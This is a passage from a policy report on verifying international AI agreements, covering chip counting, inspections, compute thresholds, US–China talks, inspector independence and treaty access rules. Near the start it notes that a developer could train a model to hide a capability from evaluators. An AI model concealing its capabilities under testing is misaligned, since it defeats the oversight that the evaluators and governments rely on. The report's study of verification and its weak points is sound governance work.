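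Capabilities are closer to what worries governments, but testing them is less conclusive. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors need to know they have the right model, that the test is secure for both parties, and that it measures what it should. Inspectors can match the tested copy to the one in use by technical means. Making sure the test measures what it should is harder, because a low score could mean that the model lacks a skill, that the testers failed to bring it out, or that the developer trained the model to hide it. Tests are therefore much better at showing that a dangerous capability exists than at ruling one out. Testing only the public product would also miss private uses, such as a large disinformation operation.

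Inspectors would need the most access to check safety practices. Wasil and colleagues imagine them reviewing code, checking that developers run the required tests, and interviewing staff about security and safety culture. A developer could evade these inspections by finishing the model in an organisation that is not registered as an AI developer. Some practices are easier to check than others. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers would be good at revealing whether a company follows cybersecurity rules that plainly affect most employees' daily work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers limits on research itself, and acknowledges that work on verification could also guide evaders.

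Verification would probably have to start by counting chips, whatever else the agreement limits, because a developer could pass every test and inspection at its known sites while training another model at a hidden site. Counting chips cannot show whether a model is dangerous, so the parties would also need some access to what runs on the chips.

### How much access the proposals need

Wasil and colleagues offered an early map of the options in 2024, sorting ten methods by the permission each requires.

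- **No consent from the suspected state:** satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- **Consent to inspectors:** visits to data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- **Agreed rules for hardware:** chips that report their location, and chips that report forbidden uses.

Some methods in the first group may still need consent. Whistleblowing is included because another government can offer rewards and protection without the state's permission. But Wasil and colleagues note that a determined state could physically stop its employees from contacting a foreign agency, and they suggest regular in-person interviews, which would usually need the state's consent. Energy monitoring requires either the electricity supplier's cooperation or espionage. The methods that need no consent at all are also the easiest for a state to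 prepare for, such as by pumping a data centre's heat into a lake.

Inspections can also miss violations. Inspectors can count chips and check serial numbers, much as American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under New START's quota of 18 visits a year, but a chip doing forbidden work looks the same as one doing permitted work. Wasil and colleagues say that visits to data centres would probably catch unauthorised training only if the chips also kept activity logs, so an agreement would need rules for the hardware as well as consent to visits.

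Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about visits, arguing that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Their clearest example is locating chips. A chip's response times to messages from servers around the world could show roughly where it is, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake the responses. Until chips are more secure, inspectors can count them and install cameras to check that they are not moved.

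Inspection visits work well for locating chips, but less well for finding out what the chips compute. To check a training run, Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors re-run parts of it on computers that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Relying on visits also worsens the transparency–security trade-off. Scher and Thiergart's argument shows that a lack of technology need not prevent verification between governments willing to open their data centres, but they assume substantial political will from the start.

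Baker and colleagues try to reduce dependence on any single method by combining six verification layers. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, and the others cover its weaknesses.

| Layer | What it detects | Main weakness | What covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code, data or results that differ from the declaration | Chips can be hacked, and one side may not trust the maker | Taps and sensors on separate devices |
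| Network taps | Traffic between chips that does not fit the declared work | They see only what passes between chips | Features inside the chip |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | More computing than the declared work needs | Small violations fit within the margin of error | Taps and chip features, which see the data itself |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an insider knows about, including hidden sites | A small, loyal team may not talk | Devices, which do not depend on loyalty |
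| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Staff may lie well | Device records to compare with the answers |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Other parties cannot easily check the claims | Evidence from shared devices |

How much combining layers helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each layer alone would miss half of all violations. If their failures are independent, all six together miss one in 64. If the three technical layers always fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, but the two groups fail independently of each other, they miss one in four. Old chips in an undeclared building, run by a small loyal team, might get past most of the layers at once. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely" independent but concede a weakness here. Chips that refuse forbidden work would be useless to a violator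 in a hidden data centre, but someone would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably by less technical means.

Some layers are also closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Cheaters will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems, and millions of insecure chips could need replacing. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they relied on published research and 18 expert interviews and did not test their answers against people trying to cheat.

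Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years, if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where they could check sensitive material without exposing it. The researchers are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields such as weapons, where verification faces severe political obstacles.

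To make these conclusions more robust, Harack and colleagues adopt pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and do not rely on speculative advances in verification. The estimate covers how long the work might take once governments commit to it, and does not include the time before they commit.

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley's August 2026 reference case illustrates how countries might choose what to verify. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and neither could carry out such a run undeclared or unmonitored. Both could continue developing AI, and each would get warning of what the other was about to train. That is less than a limit would provide, but easier to accept.

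National laws would oblige AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive narrow reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If they did not match, the secretariat could ask for managed access. The parties would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

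Inspectors under this agreement would mainly check whether each large run was declared. They would not have to judge whether a model is dangerous or learn what it is for. The reports could still reveal a lot. A series of bare totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side could combine the reports with satellite images and hiring data, or store them until it has better AI to analyse them.

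Daley therefore wants the system to have what he calls *filterability*, meaning that the monitored party can check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on a promise to ignore everything else. He says nobody knows whether this is achievable against a state, and no agreement can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

His main worry is that the problems reinforce each other. A state that fears leaks restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear of leaks worse. In the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle the signal. That was true, but the trick's usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other traces, and opponents could choose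 the assumptions that suited them. A compute threshold would invite similar arguments about how large an undeclared run the system must catch, how reliably and how soon.

As a remedy, Daley proposes that both sides test the methods together before their positions become fixed. A group of scientific experts did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. He thinks an AI agreement would need short, repeated rounds of testing, perhaps beginning unofficially.

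The case also depends on what the two governments believe about the race. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent gains from surprise, so it has little reason to give warning. Daley assumes, without arguing for it, that neither side believes this.

### Compute as an ageing measure

Critics of compute thresholds say that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do and is becoming a worse one. Better training methods produce the same capability with less compute. Models can also gain abilities without a large new training run, for example by doing more computation each time they answer a question. The same amount of compute now fits into smaller buildings than before, and developers are getting better at spreading a training run across several of them.

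The effect compounds quickly. As an illustration, if better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. The time the hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need for the run would fall from more than nine months to nine days.

Baker and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little space that almost anyone can hide them. They also define a large run as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, so the amount of compute that qualifies rises as chips improve. Daley argues more narrowly that compute is a useful warning sign for now, though not permanently, because a large run needs so many chips and so much power that it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Scher and Thiergart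 also call training compute a proxy and expect that agreements may later have to cover other stages. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of a finished model.

These replies work for an agreement that aims to learn about the newest and most powerful models before they spread, because the threshold can rise with the frontier and the runs will stay large enough to see. They don't work for one that aims to keep a particular dangerous capability from everyone for good, because the threshold has to fall as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten find that it then reaches a level where inspectors can still follow known chips but can no longer find hidden ones. Baker and colleagues accept this and say that preventing violations indefinitely is probably not viable. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare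 defences, time that states could extend by also limiting chip production and perhaps expensive research.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of two countries that pause frontier AI. As compute grows during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the other has less time to respond. Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's calibration, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries do verified and matched safety research, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but cheaper monitoring would prolong cooperation under any version of this argument.

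The objection is therefore strong against a permanent cap based on a fixed number, but much weaker against a temporary agreement that the parties can revise. Its strength also depends on what happens when a training run crosses the threshold. Baker and colleagues consider, among other rules, requiring developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities each time its training passes another set amount of compute. Compute would then determine only which models to test and when, and a poor proxy is more acceptable for that purpose than as the sole test of what is dangerous.

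### Talks between the United States and China

As of late November 2026, the United States and China are talking about AI but have announced no agreement that includes verification. On 25 September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, calling the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, but public reports don't make clear whether a separate session took place.

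US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither exchange requires an inspector, nor does the incident channel, since each government would decide what to tell the other.

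Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

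The two leaders have chosen something very hard to verify. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. To check that, an inspector would need access to military command systems, which both governments have strong reasons to refuse.

Trump's own position is compatible with several outcomes. After the summit, he told reporters that both countries wanted "moderate regulations" and spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, a reposted Epoch Times story). VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". In September, he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A government that values its lead this much may not want the reciprocal warning that Daley's case assumes.

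Chips are the most practical place to start, but the US and Chinese governments are in open dispute over them. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

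## Choosing who inspects

An agreement to count chips must also settle who counts them. Baker and colleagues would accept either a government body or a third party as the verifier. The choice affects how much inspectors report, because they have reason to please whoever can dismiss them. It also affects how willing a host is to let them in, because what they learn usually reaches their employer.

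### Five kinds of inspector

| Inspector | Who appoints and pays | Who can dismiss | What it reports, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | Each government, for its own team | The same government | Everything it sees, to its own government |
| Joint commission | Each government, for its own delegates | Each government recalls its own | Complaints and answers, to the parties in private |
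| International secretariat | Member states jointly | Member states, by vote | Findings on compliance, to a council of members |
| National regulator | The government, sometimes with fees from industry | The government | Findings to its government, and to the public where the law allows |
| Private evaluator | Usually the company it examines, though donors may pay | The company, by not inviting it back | Findings to the company, and to the public where the contract allows |

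When the parties inspect each other, the inspectors are government employees. For the INF Treaty, the American president established an On-Site Inspection Agency, which *22 U.S.C. § 2595c* names as responsible for the inspections. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2020) records that the United States left the treaty in 2019, citing a Russian violation. Russia denied the charge. The inspection rights had expired 18 years earlier, and there was no inspector whom both governments would have believed.

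A joint commission is a standing committee of the parties' own officials. It rarely inspects and mostly argues in private about what inspectors or satellites have found. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, had one called the Standing Consultative Commission. In the 1970s the United States complained there that a Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight, and the activity soon stopped. The commission failed to resolve a dispute over a much larger radar that American satellites spotted near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. Moscow said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Neither side could outvote the other, so the commission could settle a dispute only when both wanted to.

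The staff of an international secretariat work for all the members. IAEA inspectors report through the agency's director general to a board of member states, which can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. In 1992 the agency's samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s without discovering the country's undeclared programme. Members can also misuse their power to dismiss a secretariat's head. In 2002 the United States campaigned against the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, and the members voted him out before his term ended. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

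A national regulator has powers that visiting inspectors lack, such as closing a site. In an agreement between states, however, the regulator works for the host, so the other parties would have to trust a government's account of its own industry. Regulators also run short of staff. The pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat is responsible for about 20,000 plants. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that by 1996 the state's High Court thought the board's inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits, so the court required the plants most likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors too. The board had more success when it later took over assigning and paying those auditors, in an experiment described below.

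The company being evaluated can usually decline to renew a private evaluator's terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may avoid unwelcome findings to keep their access to future models. The arrangement can still be useful. METR, a non-profit evaluator, read one developer's unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The best-measured failure is in Gujarat, where private auditors often reported polluting plants as clean.

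### How a trusted third party helps

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B fears A's inspectors because A might use what they learn. Coe and Vaynman suggest in their conclusion giving access to a third party instead, which would see whatever it needs to see and report only whether B is keeping the deal. A would never learn B's weak points, so inspections wouldn't make attacking B more attractive, and B would no longer depend on A's promise not to exploit them. In principle, this removes the transparency–security trade-off.

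In practice, B has to trust the third party instead of A, and A has to trust it too. The third party must leak little of what it learns about B, whether through its own staff or through spies working for A, as happened with UNSCOM. It must also reliably report the breaches it finds, since otherwise B can cheat without A finding out.

The worked example from the trade-off model can show how much each condition matters. What follows is an illustrative extension and does not appear in Coe and Vaynman's paper. Write ℓ for the share of collateral information that reaches A, and *r* for the share of detected breaches that the inspector reports. The transparency condition becomes:

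0.36 + 1.44*rτ* ≥ 0.85 + 0.18*ℓmτ*

The security condition now requires *ℓmτ* to be at most about 1.06. Openness, τ, is still the chance that the inspector detects an attempt to cheat.

When A sends its own inspectors, ℓ and *r* are both 1, and no deal is possible when *m* = 4. A third party that passes on a quarter of the collateral information cuts the effective *m* to 1. A then needs openness of only 0.39, B can safely allow any level, and a deal is possible again.

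If the same inspector reports only half of the breaches it detects, the openness A needs rises from about 0.39 to 0.91. If it reports 40 per cent, A would need openness of 1.24, so no deal is possible, because no inspector can detect more than every attempt. The table gives the minimum openness A needs for other combinations.

| Share of collateral information that reaches A | Reports all breaches | Reports three quarters | Reports half | Reports 40% | Most openness B can allow |
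|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1 |
| A quarter | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.91 | No deal | 1 |
| Half | 0.45 | No deal | No deal | No deal | 0.53 |
| All | No deal | No deal | No deal | No deal | 0.26 |

With these numbers, the deal can survive an inspector that reports every breach but leaks up to about 56 per cent of the collateral information, or one that leaks nothing but fails to report almost two thirds of breaches. Being very good at either reporting breaches or protecting information can therefore make up for some weakness at the other, but there is little room for an inspector that is mediocre at both.

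The extension takes ℓ and *r* as given and known to everyone, though real parties would have to guess them. It also leaves out false accusations. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a compliant state may be punished anyway. An inspector biased against the host could therefore wreck an agreement too.

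The two conditions also conflict. An inspector that says only "B is in breach" protects B's secrets, but a government that has to justify sanctions will want to see evidence, which may contain those secrets. An inspector that can show less of its evidence has to rely more on its reputation for its verdict to be believed.

### What the treaty record shows

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days working with the data in an online research sprint held by the centre (Alva Myrdal Centre, *AMC Data*). One team was Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whose figures on bilateral and multilateral treaties appear above. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same 99 compliance mechanisms to look more closely at the type of inspector.

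The database codes each mechanism by who inspects, what the inspection is for and how much access the inspector gets, and the team counted how often each combination occurred. In multilateral agreements, a body created by the treaty inspected in 26 per cent of cases and an existing outside body in 21 per cent.

Agreements assign 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data to institutional bodies, although these bodies account for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters when an inspection is adversarial. That may be right, but 13 is a small number, and the pattern may arise because large multilateral treaties are more likely to have both a secretariat and a challenge procedure. The data also cover only provisions written into agreements, so the count doesn't measure how well any inspector did the job.

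Institutional inspectors also tend to have access to wider areas, whereas the parties' own inspectors get a closer look at particular items. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of party inspectors.

A shared inspectorate may not make verification stronger. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the depth of access and whether the host can delay or refuse an inspection. The top three were START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74), all between Washington and Moscow. The multilateral Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The paper concludes that multilateral agreements produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. It attributes the bilateral treaties' success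 to symmetry, because each superpower could demand whatever it had to grant.

The scoring somewhat favours bilateral treaties because it gives points for clauses protecting unilateral monitoring, which only those treaties contain, and gives the inspector's independence less weight than the number of mechanisms. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other powers, which the IAEA verified, still ranked fourth with a score of 48.82. An agreement can evidently combine a shared inspector with intrusive access when the parties want both.

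Even a good inspection system may not last. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Nearly 40 per cent of the 128 agreements studied had no oversight. The paper's categories are loose, however. It defines verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but its examples include the INF Treaty, where the parties inspected each other, and the SALT talks, whose limits the superpowers monitored mainly by satellite.

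Such looseness is expected from two days' work. About 60 people took part, including graduate students and early-career researchers, and the results appeared as short posts and charts. Two teams counted the same 99 mechanisms but attributed them to 31 and 33 agreements. The data can support the claim that pairs of states have usually inspected each other and groups of states have often shared an inspector, but they are not enough to support a recommendation about AI. The teams also recommend different things. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments and prepare an international inspectorate for later, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW.

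### What independence requires

An inspector who owns shares in the company they inspect loses money by reporting a problem. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company and require the rest of the team to disclose their holdings. Banning the whole team from owning shares would be cleaner, but many people qualified to do the work own them.

An evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for AI evaluations, already includes this rule. The rule is necessary but weak, because an evaluator on a fixed fee still wants to be hired again. Auditors in other industries therefore limit how much of their income may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 per cent. An AI audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to comply. Even if all its clients paid the same fee, it would need ten of them to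 meet a 10 per cent limit and seven to meet a 15 per cent limit, and there may not be that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues think that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

Inspectors can also have a conflict of interest when their employer does other business with the company they inspect. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to other firms. Accenture's evaluators may know that a harsh report could lose Accenture business, though this does not show that they will be lenient.

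*Security vetting* reduces the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Vetting is harder between rival states. A background check by the American government might reassure an American developer, but the Chinese government could reasonably wonder what other work the inspector does for the United States. An international inspectorate would need to vet its staff under rules that all members accept.

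*Rotation* keeps inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect, and cooling-off periods do the same for people who move between an auditor and a developer. Both are difficult to maintain when experts are scarce. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes it to lose expertise. They put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier developers. An AI inspectorate that forced people out after a few years would often train inspectors who then left to work for the developers they had inspected. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a developer advise on narrow technical questions, but not lead the audit.

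Having *several inspectors* makes it harder for one of them to hide a breach. In the extended example, if two inspectors each independently report half of the breaches they detect, together they report three quarters. If both leak the same quarter of the collateral information, the openness A needs falls from 0.91 to 0.54. But if each leaks a different quarter, A receives half of the information, and there is no deal. So it would be safer for the second inspector to recheck some of the first one's evidence than to tour the site separately.

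### Should the host choose?

A host that picks its own inspector will probably show that inspector more. It can choose someone who understands the technology and has kept secrets before, and reject anyone it suspects of spying. Competition among inspectors may also keep costs down and encourage better methods. While access is voluntary, a company that cannot choose its inspector might admit nobody. In the extended example, letting the host choose is likely to reduce ℓ, which makes a deal easier.

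It is also likely to reduce *r*, and evidence from Gujarat, where plants hired and paid their own auditors, shows by how much. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years running, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid less for an audit than the readings alone should have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them all. Duflo and colleagues found that 29 per cent of the audits reported pollution below the legal limit when it was above the limit.

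They then ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants, half of them chosen at random for a new system. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent technicians returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of audits, and the plants polluted less.

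Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones does not explain the result. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. The result may not carry over to AI. Technicians can return to a chimney and measure again, whereas evaluators may disagree about what a model's test results mean. This makes it easier to slant an AI evaluation without anyone noticing, which strengthens the case against letting developers choose their evaluators.

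Even if companies do not choose their inspectors, someone must decide whether public bodies or private firms should do the work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking was costly, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For example, public bodies do much of the aircraft checking themselves, but leave radio equipment to private auditors, whom they supervise. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the safety tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and that private firms do most audits of governance and security under public oversight, though the study did not measure which regimes worked best. They also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, whereas Brundage and colleagues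 think that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on evaluating frontier AI.

The money for inspections could come from a levy on developers, a fund run by a regulator, or insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues list all three but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

States will not give up all say over who enters their territory, so in practice governments have to settle when a state may object to an inspector. A state can reject individual IAEA inspectors even after accepting them. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. According to the agency's director general, this removed about a third of its most experienced inspectors for the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because members may strike names from the list of inspectors in advance but must accept the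 team that comes once they have been notified of an inspection.

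## Writing the access right and handling refusal

Inspectors can go only where the treaty text allows. Drafters have written that text in different ways, as five instruments show: the INF Treaty, New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, all mentioned earlier, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol and the Treaty on Open Skies. A state can add the protocol to its safeguards agreement to give inspectors access beyond its declared nuclear material. The first volume of Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (2010) covers preparations for the protocol from 1991, when Iraq's hidden programme came to light, to 1996. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory.

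### Places and triggers

The narrowest way to define where inspectors may go is to list the sites. The INF Treaty let each side visit the missile bases and support sites named in an attached memorandum, and monitor the gates of one factory. Article XI of *INF Treaty Text* (1987) describes that factory as one that assembles a missile with a stage outwardly similar to a banned one. The United States had no such factory, so Soviet inspectors could monitor a former production plant instead. Both sides would lose the right to monitor the gates if, after the treaty's second year, neither assembled any such missiles for twelve consecutive months.

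Inside a listed base, size decided what inspectors could open. They could look into any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item, and could only view and measure anything smaller from outside. A host could work out in advance which doors would have to open. (The rule would be useless for AI model weights, which fit on a portable drive.)

At Votkinsk, the Soviet hosts had to declare each large shipment before it reached the gate. The Americans could weigh and measure it, take an image of a canister's contents, and look inside a canister eight times a year. The plant could have at most two other exits, which sensors monitored. In Utah, Soviet inspectors checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to contain a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

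Under the Additional Protocol, a state's duty to give access depends on how much it has declared about a location. According to the text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a state must open any place on a declared nuclear site. At some other declared locations, such as factories that make centrifuge parts, a state that cannot give access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. The agency may also pick any other location in the country, but only to collect environmental samples, and a state that cannot allow this may offer an adjacent location. Inspectors may look around the location the agency picked only if the samples don't resolve the agency's question.

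A challenge inspection can go to any facility, but only after a state makes an accusation. The treaty annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires the request to name the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. INF visits, New START visits and Open Skies flights needed no reason, so requesting a visit or flight did not imply that the host had done anything wrong. The Additional Protocol falls between these approaches, since the IAEA gives written reasons for access but normally lets the state explain an inconsistency before requesting it.

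### Notice, duration and quotas

The most important notice period starts when the host learns which site the inspectors want to visit. For short-notice visits under the INF Treaty, inspectors gave 16 hours' notice before arriving in the country. They named the base between 4 and 24 hours after landing, and the host then had nine hours to get them there, so the base commander had at most nine hours to prepare.

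The host of a challenge inspection can have far longer, up to five days between the warning and the first look inside. It learns which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. If it dislikes the accuser's boundary for the site, it can propose a wider one, and it has 36 hours from the team's arrival to bring the inspectors there. The host and the inspectors can then argue about the boundary for another 72 hours, after which the host's version stands. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival (12 + 108 = 120 hours). Recording of vehicles leaving the site must start within 12 hours of the team's arrival, so there may be no record of the first 24 hours after the warning. Inspectors can never search people walking out or their private cars. The timetable is faster for declared facilities.

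These terms suggest a trade-off between the breadth of access and its speed. Hosts accepted nine hours for bases on a list. Under the Additional Protocol, they accept 24 hours' notice in general, and two hours or sometimes less for another building on a site that inspectors are already visiting. For a right that reaches any building in the country, they wanted days. A host could easily clean a laboratory in five days, but would struggle to dismantle a factory in that time.

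An INF visit could last up to 24 hours, plus eight more if the host agreed. A challenge inspection can last up to 84 hours. The Additional Protocol sets no limit in hours but allows access only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise.

Quotas limit how much inspections disrupt a site and how much unrelated information inspectors can pick up. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for five more, or 185 in all. New START allowed 18 a year. Ten were Type One inspections at operational bases, where inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The other eight covered weapons that were not deployed.

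START I, the previous treaty, had allowed 28 visits, and critics thought New START's 18 were too few. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that New START covered only 35 Russian sites, against 70 sites in four countries under START I, and quoted Admiral Mullen's claim of "almost twice as many inspections per facility". The number of allowed visits per site rose from 0.40 to 0.51, or about 29 per cent. Mullen's claim holds only if each Type One visit counts double, as the center argues it should, because one such visit checked data that used to take two. Both countries used the right heavily. An October tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, shows 14 American visits and 12 Russian ones, with months of the treaty year left.

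### Equipment, records and interviews

Settling small practical details in advance leaves a party fewer excuses to refuse an inspection. INF inspectors could bring tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, and the host could examine the equipment on arrival to make sure it did nothing else. On most visits, only the host could operate a camera, so when inspectors wanted a photograph, their escort took it with an instant camera and each side kept a print. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a type of aircraft for carrying inspectors counted as agreed unless the other side objected within ten days.

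The Additional Protocol lets inspectors examine relevant records at some locations but does not mention interviews. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to interview staff with the host's representatives in the room, which may discourage employees from revealing what they know. INF inspectors asked the escort their questions, and anything still unclear went into a report that both sides signed.

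### Shielding and what the host offers instead

Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate access to each place and object. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove papers, log off computers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The host may propose that inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In exceptional cases, it may admit only one inspector to a room. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable, and cannot keep irrelevant material.

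The Additional Protocol allows shielding for safety and security, and to protect commercial information and secrets that could help others build weapons. A state can say in advance where it expects to use managed access, which seems wise because shielding looks less suspicious if the host announced it long before anyone asked to inspect.

The treaties differ most in what happens when shielding leaves doubt. A host that restricts a challenge inspection must "make every reasonable effort" to answer the concern another way, so it can fail to answer the concern and still claim to have complied. Under the Additional Protocol, shielding must not stop the agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance. The INF Treaty went further. A launch canister of the banned type counted as a complete missile unless its owner proved to the other side's satisfaction that it was not one, so a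 canister that the Soviets refused to open would be counted as a missile.

### Who settles disputes

The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met whenever either party asked, but it could not decide anything without the agreement of both. New START and Open Skies had similar commissions. The IAEA's board can vote, and it can report a state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

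Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

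| Instrument | Where, and what triggers access | Notice | Quota and duration | Who can block it | Status, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF portal monitoring at Votkinsk | Gates of one factory; no suspicion needed | None; inspectors lived there | Continuous for 13 years; up to 30 inspectors | Nobody | Ended 31 May 2001; treaty ended August 2019 |
| New START visits | Declared bases and facilities; no suspicion needed | 32 hours before arrival; site named afterwards | 18 a year (10 Type One, 8 Type Two) | No vote, but a host could exempt sites temporarily | No visits after March 2020; treaty expired February 2026 |
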